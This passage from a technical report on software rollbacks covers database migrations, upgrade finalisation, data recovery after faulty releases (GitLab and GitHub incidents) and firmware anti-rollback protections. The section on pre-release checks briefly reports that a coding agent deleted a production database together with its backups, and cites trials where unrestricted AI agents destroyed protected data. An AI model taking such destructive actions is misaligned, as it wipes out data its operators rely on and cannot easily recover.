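After step 5, the team can no longer safely return to version 1 or 2, although there is no outward sign of this. When version 4 deactivates an account, it changes `state` to "inactive" and leaves `status` at "active". If it deactivates 40 accounts in the first week and the team then returns to version 2, all 40 customers can log in again. The team could run a script to update `status` before the rollback, but, as before, they would have to guess between "suspended" and "closed". Returning to version 3 is safe because it reads `state`, but version 3 does not correct the 40 `status` entries, so a further rollback to version 2 still fails.

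PlanetScale, a database hosting company, rates removing an unused column as low-risk and says the only danger is needing the data later. For the accounts, that is exactly the original problem. The distinction between the 300 suspended and 700 closed customers is kept until the sixth step, which removes the column. The team can at least choose when to take that step, and can save a copy of the column first.

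"Unused" must also mean unused by everyone who shares the database. In Hodgson's (2023) example, one service writes a blog's articles and another reads them from the same database. PlanetScale notes that as a company grows, more teams come to use a database, including analysts. A forgotten monthly report may still read `status`, and step 6 would then break it.

Teams should change the database structure and the program in separate releases. Barnett's *Backward compatible database changes* argues, among other reasons, that changing two critical systems at once doubles the risk that something goes wrong. A team adding a column has to change the database before the program that uses it, and a team removing one has to change the program first, as PlanetScale instructs its own developers. A rollback reverses the order. If a single release drops a column and installs the program that no longer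 needs it, the previous program cannot run until someone adds the column back, and its contents will already be gone. An approver can spot this without following the program's logic, because a migration script usually deletes or renames a column with a plainly worded command.

The method is slow. *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (Heaton, 2015) describes how Stripe moved information about its customers' businesses into a new table. The company wrote to the old and new structures together while copying the old data, then answered requests for the old records from the new table, and only after that changed its programs to use the new table directly. Heaton calls the later cleanup "surprisingly challenging". Smaller teams will be tempted to merge steps. Combining steps 1 to 3 in one release is almost as safe if the database changes first, but combining steps 4 and 5 removes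 the version they would most want to return to.

### Migrations that stop halfway

A migration can also fail partway, and then neither rolling back the program nor continuing the deployment helps, because neither version can handle all the data. Suppose the script that overwrites `status` stops after 600 of the 1,000 accounts. Version 1 has no rule for the 600 that are now "inactive", and version 2 has none for the 400 that are still "suspended" or "closed".

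Running this script again would complete the conversion, because it only looks for the two old words. Other conversions corrupt data if they run twice. Suppose a script multiplies order totals by 100 to turn pounds into pence, but stops halfway and is restarted. A £50 order converted before the script stopped goes from 50 to 5,000 and then to 500,000. To prevent this, the developer has to make the script record which rows it has finished. Expand-and-contract avoids the problem more simply. The script reads from one column and writes to another, so the original values are still there and a second run gives the same result as the first.

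For a small table, the team can run the migration as a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. The migration in Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations*, for example, copies the old rows in the same transaction that changes the structure, so a failure leaves neither change in place. Some databases do not permit this. MySQL makes most structural changes permanent one by one, so a migration with five of them can stop after the third. On a table with hundreds of millions of rows, a single transaction may block other work for hours. Teams copy tables that large in batches instead, and have to plan for a batch failing.

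An approver can ask what state the data would be in if the script stopped in the middle, and whether the old or new version of the program could run on it. If neither could, the only way back is to restore a backup, which loses everything written since the backup was made.

### Upgrading the database itself

Database software also has its own stored formats, so its makers face the same difficulty each time they release a new version. Several have built a form of two-phase deployment into their products. The operator first installs the new version on every machine, where it continues to use the old formats. A separate step, often called finalisation, then switches on the new formats.

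In CockroachDB, a database that spreads its data over many machines, that second step needs no one's approval unless the operator has arranged it. According to Cockroach Labs' *Upgrade CockroachDB self-hosted*, the manual for version 26.3, finalisation, which completes the deployment, starts automatically as soon as the last machine has rejoined with the new version. It then changes system tables and indexes, and once it begins, operators can no longer return to the previous major version. To keep a rollback available, an operator has to set `cluster.auto_upgrade.enabled` to false beforehand. An operator who forgets can only restore a backup to a new set of machines running the previous version.

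CockroachDB's operators can reverse a minor update, which stays within one major version, at any time by reinstalling the earlier program. Having done so is weak evidence that they could roll back a major update.

Redpanda, which stores streams of messages and passes them between programs, also finalises upgrades automatically by default. According to Redpanda's *Defer Upgrade Finalization*, this happens "within seconds" of the last machine's restart. If the operator switches automatic finalisation off in advance, the new version writes nothing to disk that would prevent a downgrade, and the operator can return to the old version repeatedly.

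YugabyteDB, another database that runs on many machines, also leaves new formats off until finalisation and permits a rollback before then. But Yugabyte says that after an upgrade, operators can no longer use point-in-time recovery to return the data to any moment before the upgrade. Operators may therefore still be able to roll back the software when they can no longer restore the data this way.

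MongoDB requires operators to confirm before they enable data formats that an older version could not read. After a new version is installed, the "feature compatibility version" setting stays at its old value and these formats remain off. An operator raises the setting with a command, which since version 7.0 has failed unless it includes `confirm: true`. MongoDB's engineers added this requirement because they feared that customers would find out too late that they could not downgrade on their own. According to MongoDB's *setFeatureCompatibilityVersion (database command)*, from version 7.0 an operator who had changed the setting needed help from the company's support staff to reinstall an older version.

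MongoDB has since relaxed this. From version 8.3, operators can go back to the immediately previous minor or major version, but no further, according to MongoDB's *Downgrade 8.3 to 8.2*. Confirmation is still required. The manual page for the command in version 8.3 also describes a trial run, in which MongoDB simulates the change and reports an error if it finds data that the target version could not handle. An approver can ask for the result, but a later trial may give a different one if programs have started using a new feature.

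The company still advises operators to run a new version for a while before they raise the setting, much like Amazon's bake period. If incompatible data exists, the command to lower the setting again fails, and the operator has to remove that data before retrying.

Worse, a change to the feature compatibility version (FCV) can stall partway. The database then stays in an in-between state until somebody retries the command and completes it, according to MongoDB's *Review handling of transitional downgrading/upgrading FCVs in dryRun mode*. If an upgrade stops after passing its check for incompatible data, any attempt to downgrade will also fail until the operator completes the upgrade, according to the manual for 8.3. A plan to roll back by lowering the FCV and reinstalling the old version would not work in that situation, and few people would discover this before they needed to use the plan.

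### Evidence from 123 upgrade failures

Companies seldom publish their failures, so it is hard to establish how often versions handle data incompatibly in practice. Zhang and colleagues searched the public issue trackers of eight open-source systems, including Cassandra and the file system HDFS. They looked for resolved bugs containing the word "upgrade", in the title for reports from before 2018 and anywhere in the text for later ones. They then drew cases at random, one per system in each round, and discarded those unrelated to the change of version. At least two researchers examined each of the 123 remaining cases. Some of the smaller systems soon ran out of cases, so Cassandra and HDFS account for 82 of the 123, and the results describe those two better than the other six.

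Incompatibility between the versions caused 77 of the failures, and most of the others occurred because the upgrade procedure interfered with the system's normal work. Of the 77, about 46 involved stored data, a little over a third of the whole sample, and the other 31 or so involved network messages. In 50 of the 77 cases, one version could not parse the other's data. In the other 27, it parsed the data but handled it wrongly, as the shop's old program did with the number 4000.

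In 24 cases, the developers had written code to read the other version's format, but that code was faulty. Version numbers in the data, which Amazon and many others recommend, also failed in some cases. HDFS developers once raised the format number in version 0.20 from 19 to 31. Later versions treated any file numbered above 24 as compressed, so they could not read the uncompressed files from version 0.20.

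These failures were unusually serious. Developers gave 38% of them the highest priority, "Blocker", compared with 10% of other bugs in the same systems. Both figures exclude Cassandra, which uses a different scale but shows a similar gap (18% against 6%). Two thirds of the upgrade failures affected all or most users, and 34 of the 123 brought down the whole group of machines. An earlier study of a somewhat different set of systems found that 24% of failures affected that many users.

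For 112 of the failures, the reports contained enough information to compare dates. People reported 70 of these (63%) only after the new version had come out. The developers' own tests had missed them, although close to 90% required no special timing and all could occur with three machines or fewer.

The sample covers upgrade failures rather than rollbacks, and it leaves out failures whose reports never used the word "upgrade". It also may not represent commercial software, whose makers keep their bug reports private.

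The researchers also built a testing tool, DUPTester, which simulates three machines on one computer. It runs the old version with the developers' existing test cases, then starts the new version on the data left behind. It also tests a rolling upgrade and adding machines that run the new version to a group running the old one. In four systems it found 20 failures that the researchers believe nobody had reported before, 14 of which crash the upgraded machine. However, it caught only five of the 15 known failures they tried from their sample, so a clean result is weak evidence that an upgrade is safe. All three scenarios test only upgrades, while Amazon's tests include the downgrade.

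Even so, one of the 20 failures involves returning to the old version. Cassandra 4.0 cannot start if version 3.11.4 has stored data in a format called COMPACT STORAGE. Before it stops, version 4.0 writes to its commit log, the file in which a database records changes before making them. Version 3.11.4 cannot read the new log, so it crashes too. An operator who copied the machine's files before starting 4.0 can restore them. Otherwise, neither version will run.

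## Recovering data that faulty code has already damaged

Even when the old version can run safely and read every record, some records may contain wrong values. A rollback prevents further damage but doesn't correct those values. Suppose a service makes 50 writes a second to its database, and a faulty release damages 2% of them without causing an error. If someone notices after six hours, the service has already made 1,080,000 writes, of which 21,600 are bad. The rollback may take minutes, but correcting the bad writes without losing the 1,058,400 good ones is much harder, and each method has drawbacks.

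| Method | What it needs | What it loses in the example | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restore | A complete copy from before the release | All 1,058,400 good writes, and everything written between the copy and the release | At once if the copy is missing or unreadable; later if it already contains the damage |
| Recovery to a chosen moment | A copy and an unbroken log of all changes since | All 1,058,400 good writes | Recovery stops at a gap in the log, or the chosen moment was too late and some damage returns |
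| Selective repair | A way to find the damaged rows, and a source of correct values | Nothing, if both are complete | Often not at all; rows that the repair missed simply stay wrong |
| Replay on a repaired copy | A copy from before the release and a log of what users asked for | Little, but some results differ from what users saw | Requests fail or give new results, or new work arrives faster than the replay can absorb it |

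### Full restore and recovery to a chosen moment

A full restore returns the database to the moment of the backup, which is seldom the moment of the release. If the last backup ran ten hours before the release, restoring it also discards 1,800,000 writes that the old version made correctly. Point-in-time recovery keeps those writes. The operator restores the backup, and the database then replays its log of changes up to a moment just before the release. Replaying later changes would repeat the damage, because good and bad writes made after the release are mixed in the log.

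Not every database keeps such a log by default. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares four common databases. MySQL keeps a log by default, while PostgreSQL and MariaDB do so only if a setting is changed. SQLite, which stores a database in a single file, has no log for this purpose, so its users can return only to their last copy.

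The three researchers, who develop a database tool, also ran a fixed set of typical mistakes on the four systems, such as deleting a table or overwriting every row. Without preparation, none of the systems could undo a mistake after committing it, and 15 to 18 of the mistakes on each system destroyed protected rows permanently. The minimum backup that each system's makers recommend was enough to recover all of those rows. This confirms that the documented procedures work, but the experiment did not measure how much good data a restore would lose, because it made no legitimate writes between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore also left in place an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

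Some databases have a quicker undo, though it tends to cover deletions rather than wrong values. ClickHouse can restore a deleted table for 480 seconds by default, and the six hours in the example are 45 times as long. Cassandra saves a snapshot before anyone deletes or empties a table, but not before an ordinary update. When Kaya and colleagues let AI agents act freely on Cassandra, these snapshots undid 82 of 83 losses, and the other loss came from an update. Faulty application code does most of its damage through ordinary updates and new rows, so approvers should give these undo features little weight.

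### GitLab in January 2017

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted much of its main database and then found that most of its backups were unusable. A faulty release did not cause the deletion, but if one had damaged the data that evening, GitLab would have had to rely on the same backups.

Load on GitLab's database rose at about 19:00 UTC, partly because of spam. By 23:00 the second database server, which kept a live copy of the first, had fallen so far behind that copying stopped. The first server had already deleted the log entries that the second still needed, and GitLab did not archive them. Engineers therefore emptied the data directory on the second server to copy everything again, but the copying program appeared to hang. At about 23:30 one of them tried to empty the directory again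 but ran the command on the first server by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, after it had removed around 300 GB.

| Possible source | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's storage service | Empty. The export program was for version 9.2 of PostgreSQL and the database was version 9.6, so every run ended in an error. The receiving mail system rejected the warning emails because they were not properly signed |
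| Snapshots of whole disks | GitLab had not switched them on for the database servers, since it assumed that its other methods were enough |
| Live copy on the second server | Engineers had just emptied it |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot, taken by hand at 17:20 | Usable, and about six hours old |

GitLab restored its data from the extra snapshot because the alternative would have lost nearly four times as much work. An engineer had made the snapshot only to get recent data for a load test. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. The routine that prepares test data removes webhooks, the automatic notices that GitLab sends to other systems, so engineers loaded the original snapshot into a separate database and copied the webhooks from there. They also raised every record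 counter by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the numbers of lost ones.

GitLab's service was fully back at about 18:00 on 1 February. It had lost the database changes since 17:20 the day before, which GitLab estimates affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The code repositories survived because GitLab stores them separately, and it used them to recreate the lost projects in a bare form. GitLab said in its own review that nobody had tested the backups regularly because no one had been responsible for doing so.

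### Repairing only the damaged rows

A selective repair changes only damaged rows, so engineers have to identify them. Suppose each row records which version last wrote it, and the faulty version ran on one machine in ten. That version made 108,000 of the 1,080,000 writes and damaged a fifth of them. The other 972,000 writes can be ignored. If the inputs for the 108,000 values still exist, engineers can recompute each value with correct code and replace those that differ, without losing any good data.

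If the faulty version ran on every machine, all 1,080,000 writes carry its version number, which narrows the search only to those six hours. The engineers then need another way to find the damaged records, such as looking for the kind of discount that triggers the fault.

A version number stored on a database row identifies only the software version that last wrote to it. Suppose the faulty version records a balance of £10 instead of £100, and a machine running the old version then adds a £20 deposit. The row now shows £30 and has the old version's number, so a search for rows written by the faulty version misses it. A separate history avoids this by recording the version, the old value and the new value for each write. At 50 writes a second and 500 bytes a write, six hours of history would take up only 540 MB.

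As with a schema migration, the program has to save the old value before it writes. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for AI agents that work on the same systems, builds this step into every tool. But the saved data disappears when the agent's session commits its work, which is far too early to help with a fault that somebody finds six hours later.

A system that keeps old values also needs a way to restore them. *MoM* (2026) tested this on the memory of AI agents. In its experiment, a fact was stored and then overwritten with an error, and the agent was later told that the error was wrong without being given the fact again. The agent recovered the fact in every case when its memory kept earlier versions, and in no case when it didn't. Another system, Graphiti, kept all the old facts but recovered none because it had no operation for making an old fact current again. A team that keeps a history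 table should therefore write and test the repair script in advance.

Operators can recover the old values of rows that existed before the release by restoring a backup on a separate machine, which leaves the live data untouched. The backup will not contain rows that the faulty version created.

### When correct code reads bad rows

Damage spreads when other programs compute new values from bad rows. Suppose each customer accounts for ten of the writes in the example, and a correct program adds up those ten to make a total. If the damage is random, the chance that all ten writes are good is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. So although only 2% of the writes were wrong, about 18% of the totals are, or roughly 19,800 out of 108,000. With 50 writes per customer, about 64% of the totals would be wrong.

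Engineers could not identify these totals from the history, because a correct program wrote them. They would need a record of which rows went into each total. *MemTX* (2026), another design for agent memory, keeps such a record. When someone withdraws a stored belief, *MemTX* also withdraws the beliefs that depend on it and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It cannot repair a derived record if nobody recorded its sources, and the same limit applies to a business report that an analyst copied into a spreadsheet.

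A repair must also spare newer data, just as the down migration had to spare the 25 customers who had become active again. In *Baseline* (2025), which concerns version histories for data, undoing a write should likewise have no effect on any place that someone has since written to. A repair script should therefore change a row only if it still contains the damaged value, and leave the rest for a person to check.

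### GitHub in October 2018

GitHub, a larger host of software projects, had working backups but still needed a day to recover, because two copies of its databases had each accepted writes that the other lacked. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance on network equipment cut off its main data centre on the US East Coast at 22:52 UTC on 21 October. The connection returned after 43 seconds, but by then the program that manages GitHub's databases had begun to put West Coast servers in charge, and applications started sending their writes there.

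The East Coast databases contained a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast. By the time engineers understood this, the West Coast databases had taken more than 30 minutes of new writes. Going back to the East Coast copy would have discarded them. GitHub put preserving data ahead of a quick recovery, so it continued from the West Coast copy and set the missing East Coast writes aside in logs. This made the site unusable for many people, because applications on the East Coast could not handle the delay of writing across the country.

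At 23:19 GitHub also paused webhooks and the building of users' web pages. Its *October 21 Incident Report* (2018), published during the outage, told users that this was to protect their data. GitHub then planned to rebuild the East Coast databases from backups, let them catch up with the West Coast, and switch back. It made backups every four hours and tested restoring them at least daily, but it had never had to rebuild an entire cluster from backup, and downloading, checking and loading several terabytes took hours. By 11:12 the next morning, the East Coast databases were the primary ones again. Many of the copies that answer read requests were still hours behind, and they fell further behind as users in Europe and America started work. GitHub had told users to expect recovery in two hours because it assumed the copies would catch up at a steady rate. They caught up at 16:24, and GitHub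 declared the incident over at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes.

One of the busiest clusters had 954 stranded writes. GitHub was still sorting these out when it published its analysis nine days later, so its statement that no user data was lost was somewhat premature. It could merge some of the writes automatically, users had already repeated others, and it expected to have to ask users about still others. More than five million webhook events had also built up during the pause. When GitHub began to process them, about 200,000 had passed an expiry time, and the system dropped them before anyone noticed.

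### Rewind, repair, replay

GitHub's 954 writes were few enough for people to examine. For the 1,080,000 in the example, it would be better to run the users' requests again through correct code. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail server that could do this, in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator returns all the server's files, including the operating system and the mail program, to a snapshot from before the fault.
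2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the fault in any way, even by installing a different mail program.
3. **Replay.** The undo system sends the users' requests since the snapshot to the repaired server, which carries them out afresh.

Replaying an ordinary database log would write the faulty results over the repair, because such a log records results. Brown and Patterson instead placed a program between the users and the mail server to record each request, such as "delete this message", before the server interpreted it. The program also gave every message a permanent name, because the numbers that mail programs normally use change whenever someone adds or removes a message. Replay uses the same code as normal operation, so faults in that code are likely to appear before an emergency.

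Replaying requests can produce results that contradict what users have already seen. The system keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay, ignoring new messages and changes in order. If a message the user had read is now missing or different, the system puts a note in the mailbox explaining why. If a user had filed a message in a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute folder under "Lost & Found".

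Users may also have made decisions based on the old results. If a user read a garbled message and deleted it, and the replay produces a readable version, the system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide again. If the faulty server refused to create a folder and the user chose another name, the replay does not create the first folder, because the user no longer needs it.

Once a sender has been told that a message failed, the system must not deliver it hours later, because the sender may have telephoned instead. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final failure notice, typically by four hours, and meanwhile had the sender told that the server would keep trying. An operator who repairs the server in that time can deliver the mail without contradicting what the sender was told. The approach suits e-mail, where people are used to delays, better than services whose users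 need a final answer at once.

The experiment simulated 10,000 users at peak load for 30 minutes. Recording requests added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The storage system's own restore took only eight seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots, so an operator who had gone back too far could not have returned. The system replayed 8.8 requests a second, while 6.7 a second arrived at peak. The worked example receives 50 writes a second, so replaying six hours of them at that speed would take 34 hours, during which new writes would keep arriving. Brown and Patterson attributed the slow replay to having to log in again for every request.

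These figures measure speed and storage, not whether operators recover better with the tool. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested it with human participants and reported that it made the service more dependable, though parts of its behaviour needed improvement.

### Replaying everything except the damage

Recent work on recovery from attacks has made replay faster and more selective. *ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) restores a snapshot, removes the attacker's operations from the database's log of statements, and reruns the remaining statements in order. A web application gives each request temporary, exclusive use of a database connection, so the attacker's statements can be identified by the connection and the exact times it was used. This requires detailed system logs and small additions to the software the application runs on, which slowed responses by up to 19.8%.

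In tests on ten applications with up to 150 simultaneous connections, recovery was 99.9% accurate. An earlier tool, SANARE, instead uses machine learning to infer which request caused each database operation. On one application, all of its assignments were correct with one user, but only 14% were correct with 150. This is a good reason to record, as each change is made, which request made it, rather than infer it afterwards.

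ANCORA replayed 110.7 database operations a second. If the service in the example could match that rate, it would replay its 1,058,400 good writes in about 2 hours 40 minutes while closed, or 4 hours 50 minutes if it stayed open and added 50 new writes a second to the queue. *Ultraverse* (2022) reduces the work by replaying only the later statements that depend on the removed one, which it finds by comparing the table columns that each statement reads and writes.

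This filtering is less useful after a faulty release than after an attack. The 21,600 bad writes came from genuine customers, and removing them would delete their orders along with the errors. Replaying old statements can also bring damage back. If the application read a wrong balance of £10, added £20 and issued a statement storing £30, replaying that statement will store £30 again. Replaying the original requests through a corrected program avoids both problems, but is possible only if the team was recording those requests before the fault occurred.

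### What to check before the release

An approver should ask when someone last restored a backup successfully, not when the backup job last ran. GitLab's job ran every day without producing a backup. If a system takes 180,000 writes an hour and its newest tested backup is 24 hours old at release, a full restore will lose 4,320,000 writes from before the release, plus all those made since. Making a backup just before the release and restoring it on another machine prevents most of the pre-release loss. The test should cover the full volume of data and measure how long the restore takes, because GitHub's daily tests had not prepared it to rebuild whole clusters under load.

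The live system's credentials should not be able to delete the backups. Kaya and colleagues describe how a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted a production database together with the backups on the same storage volume. In their trials with small AI models, 392 runs without restrictions or special preparation ended in a permanent loss of protected rows. In 215 of these, the only loss was a backup copy stored beside the original data, often because the task was to remove everything not on a list and the list omitted the copy. Taking away the agent's permission to delete tables mostly prevented this on PostgreSQL and MySQL. An administrator can check whether the application's account is able to delete backups by logging in with it and trying to delete one made for the test.

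Finally, the team needs to detect damage before the last good copy expires. Suppose it keeps daily backups for seven days, and a report reveals the fault on the tenth day. By then, every remaining copy contains damage, and the faulty code has made 864,000 bad writes. Change logs and histories of old values can expire in the same way. Comparing each day's totals with an independent source, such as the bank's record of payments, would probably have exposed the fault within a day. If only a monthly job would reveal the fault, the team should keep a copy from before the release until that job has run and someone has checked the results.

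## Updating firmware on devices that keep their own state

A company can usually repair its own servers directly, but the cameras, routers and phones it has sold are harder to reach because customers have them. These devices store settings and other data alongside their firmware, or built-in software. Makers usually call a firmware rollback a downgrade. A downgrade can fail because the old firmware cannot read data the new firmware stored, because the device does not accept the old firmware, or because the old firmware never reaches the device.

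### Two slots and a trial start

If a device has room for only one copy of its firmware, an update overwrites the version in use, and a power cut halfway through can leave nothing that starts. Many devices therefore have two storage areas, called slots. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes the procedure for phones. Suppose a phone runs version 7 from slot A when version 8 arrives:

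1. The phone marks slot B as unusable and writes version 8 there, while the owner goes on using version 7.
2. It reads slot B back and compares the contents with a fingerprint supplied with the update.
3. It selects slot B for the next start, and the owner restarts the phone.
4. The bootloader, a small program that runs first and chooses the slot, tries version 8. Version 7 is still intact in slot A.
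5. If version 8 starts and passes a check, the phone marks slot B as successful. If several attempts fail, the bootloader returns to slot A.

This works well when an update fails to start. But Android's check mainly confirms that the stored system is uncorrupted, so an exact copy of bad code passes. If version 8 drains the battery by noon, the phone still marks it as successful. When version 9 arrives, the phone writes it over version 7, the copy it could have rolled back to.

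Espressif's chips run many small connected devices. Its *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* describes how new firmware runs a self-test, which Espressif leaves to the device's developer. If the firmware reports an error, the device returns to the previous version. An older edition of Espressif's *Over The Air Updates (OTA)* advises developers to keep the test short, because a power cut during it can trigger a rollback of good firmware.

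### What the second slot does not duplicate

The slots contain only firmware. A phone normally has one copy of the owner's data and settings, which both firmware versions use, because a second copy would double the space they take up.

Android 10 added a temporary way to restore this data, which the Android Open Source Project calls a user data checkpoint. While a new version is starting, the phone saves the old contents of whatever it changes and restores them if the start fails. It discards the saved contents near the end of a successful start, before it stores any new pictures or messages. Makers can set the phone to discard them earlier if its storage fills up, so a nearly full phone may lose this protection while the new version is still starting.

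| On the device | Copies | After a failed trial start | A week after a successful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Two, until the next update | The old version returns | The old version is still in its slot, but the device may not accept it |
| Settings and user data | One | The old contents return if the device kept a checkpoint | They stay as the new version left them |
| Anti-rollback counter | One | Unchanged, if the device waits for a successful start before raising it | It may have risen |

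### When old firmware cannot read the new state

New firmware may convert a device's stored settings. After a rollback, the old firmware may be unable to read them correctly, just as an old program may be unable to read a migrated database. The settings are harder to fix than a database because it is hard to run a repair script on a device such as a camera.

According to the *Downgrade Notices* from Q-SYS, which makes audio and video equipment for meeting rooms, its cameras have stored their internal state in a new format since version 10.0, which is also the version that converts it back. A camera on 10.1 or later must therefore install 10.0 before anything older. If an operator skips that step, the camera may lose its settings, restart endlessly or stop working altogether. The faulty version must also run well enough to install 10.0.

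Rolling back the Core, the central processor of a Q-SYS installation, from version 10.2 to 9.13 takes three steps, and someone has to resend the installation's design to it after each one. A university with 40 Cores would need 120 manual transfers. Going back to version 9.4 to fix a sound fault would also delete the Core's user accounts and disable access control. Cores with one particular network chip cannot go below 9.12, so two Cores of the same model and version can have different rollback limits.

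Digi's *DAL Firmware Downgrade*, updated in July 2026, covers routers whose older firmware cannot parse a configuration saved by newer firmware. Digi warns that a downgrade resets the router to its factory settings. Its workaround is to log in before the downgrade and delete the format version from the configuration file. Any settings that exist only in the new format remain, which may be why Digi does not guarantee the result or recommend the method for critical infrastructure. A router's configuration includes the connection staff would use to repair it, so if the configuration fails to load at a remote site, they may have to travel there.

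Downgrading a SonicWall firewall while keeping its current settings can corrupt its configuration. SonicWall's *How to Understand and Resolve Settings Corruption* warns that older firmware forces settings it does not recognise into unrelated parts of the configuration. For example, user authentication settings can end up among those for VPNs, the encrypted connections between sites. Problems may appear only as people make further changes, and upgrading again does not repair them. SonicWall does not support any direct downgrade that keeps the current settings, even from version 5.8.1.13 to 5.8.1.12.

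A supported way to go back is to start the old firmware with factory settings and then import a settings file saved under that version or an earlier one, so somebody must have exported the file before the update. Importing it also discards any changes made since the export. For example, if an administrator blocked an attacker's address in the firewall three days after the update, importing the old file unblocks that address.

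Google lists a related weakness in ChromeOS, its operating system for laptops. A ChromeOS rollback erases the laptop but keeps some settings, such as network connections, in encrypted form. If the laptop loses power after the erasure, it loses the key needed to decrypt those settings.

### Restore, wipe or retain: rolling back an Android app

Android has a separate facility for rolling back individual apps and system modules. e Foundation's *Rollback Manager*, a copy of the guide in Android's source code, explains that when a phone installs an update with rollback enabled, it saves the old app and its data. The phone can restore both for 14 days by default, or until the app's next update. Outside testing, only apps on an approved list can use the facility.

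The data can be treated in three ways, which Wang, in *Expose ROLLBACK_DATA_POLICY_*, as system api*, defines in the code. Suppose a notes app contained 180 notes at the update and the owner has since written 20 more:

| Policy | App data after the rollback | Notes left |
|---|---|---|
| Restore (default) | As it was when the phone installed the update | 180 |
| Wipe | Empty | 0 |
| Retain | Unchanged | 200, if the old version can read them |

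Retaining the data safely therefore requires two-phase deployment.

The documentation has contained errors on this point. Wang's definition described "retain" as not yet implemented, although the code already left the data alone. Wang's *Implement ROLLBACK_DATA_POLICY_RETAIN* later corrected the comment. In another change in the e Foundation copy, the code uses 1 for "wipe" and 2 for "retain", but the accompanying guide reverses them. A tester who follows the guide and enters 1 to keep the data will lose it on rollback.

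The phone can start a rollback itself, for example after an app crashes or freezes five times within a minute. Under the default policy, the owner could lose 20 notes without having asked for a rollback. If the phone lacks space for the backup or cannot finish preparing it within ten seconds, it installs the update anyway, and no rollback is available. A rollback also does not undo changes the app has made elsewhere in the system.

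### How an anti-rollback counter works

A device may not start old firmware even if that firmware is intact and can read all the data. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains why. Suppose version 8 closes a known security hole in version 7, and an attacker gains control of a phone running version 8, but only until the next restart. If the phone accepted version 7, the attacker could install it, restart, and use the old hole to take control permanently. Checking the maker's signature would not prevent this, because the maker signed version 7 too.

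The maker therefore gives each firmware image a security value, separate from its version number, and the device stores a minimum. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* requires the image's value to be at least as high as the stored minimum. If the minimum is 3, a locked phone will not start an image with a value of 2. Versions 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 may all have the value 3, in which case this rule allows the phone to move freely among them.

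On a phone with two slots, the stored value should rise only after the new version has proved that it can start:

| Moment | Stored value | Version 7 (value 2) | Version 8 (value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | Running | Not installed |
| Trial start of version 8 | 2 | Can still start | Running on trial |
| First restart after version 8 passes | 3 | Blocked | Running |

After that restart, version 7 is still complete in slot A, but the phone can no longer use it. The restart is an ordinary one that may come days after the update, so the owner has no reason to notice the change. Espressif's chips also raise their stored value only once the new firmware counts as valid.

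The Android Open Source Project describes another rule for systems whose users may choose to return to an older version. The device stores the highest value that still allows every working slot to start, which is 2 in the example. The owner can then return to version 7, but so can an attacker, because the device applies the same check to both.

Android's compatibility rules (Android Open Source Project, *9.10. Device Integrity*) require rollback protection and storage that reveals tampering, but they do not make the stored value permanent in every case. Under Android's reference design, unlocking the phone resets this value to zero but also erases the owner's data. Some makers instead keep the value in fuses, microscopic parts of the chip that an electrical pulse permanently changes, so nobody can lower it afterwards.

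### OnePlus in January 2026

On 18 January 2026, owners of OnePlus phones began to report that they could not go back from version 16.0.3.501 of ColorOS, the system OnePlus uses in China. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Oneplus phone update introduces hardware anti-rollback* describes how one owner's OnePlus 13 went into an emergency mode after the owner installed ColorOS 15, and how a rescue tool could not revive it. The next day, a forum member posted a warning with chat logs, advice from paid repair services and reports that phones had needed new motherboards after failed downgrades.

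Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported that the update blew a fuse, and that installing older systems would probably leave phones unfixable with the usual repair tools. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* and Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* carried similar warnings. All three rely on the same forum thread, directly or through other sites, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than the thread alone. The number of damaged phones is unknown.

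OnePlus replied on 27 January in a statement to Android Authority, published in *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). The company said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update. Until then, customers who wanted to downgrade could contact its after-sales service. OnePlus confirmed that this also applied to OxygenOS, its system for other countries. The statement doesn't mention fuses or damaged phones, and it refers to versions 16.0.2.50x, possibly by mistake, where the press had named 16.0.3.50x.

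The pause on downgrades could be temporary even though the fuse is permanent, because OnePlus could rebuild an older system with a higher security value that a phone with a blown fuse would accept. Copies of the old system that owners had already saved would still have the lower value and be dangerous to install. This is an inference, since the statement does not explain how OnePlus meant to bring downgrades back.

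The sources only partly show what happened next. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* reports that OnePlus removed its official downgrade packages and later began releasing packages for going back from OxygenOS 16. That entry is undated but comes before the one on the company's statement, so the releases may have started before the promise. Notebookcheck's *OnePlus releases new February 2026 OxygenOS update* shows that a routine update followed, but not that it restored downgrades on every affected phone. *It's official* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that OnePlus withdrew from the United States and Europe in July and began to wind down OxygenOS, while its businesses in India and China continued. So some owners probably regained an official way to downgrade, but they depended on OnePlus to supply it, and OnePlus could leave their market.

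Version numbers were not a reliable way to tell which builds were dangerous. For the OnePlus 15, DroidWin rated the build ending in .501 as safe and the one ending in .503 as unsafe. For the OnePlus 13, it also warned against 15.0.0.862, which looks older than either OnePlus 15 build.

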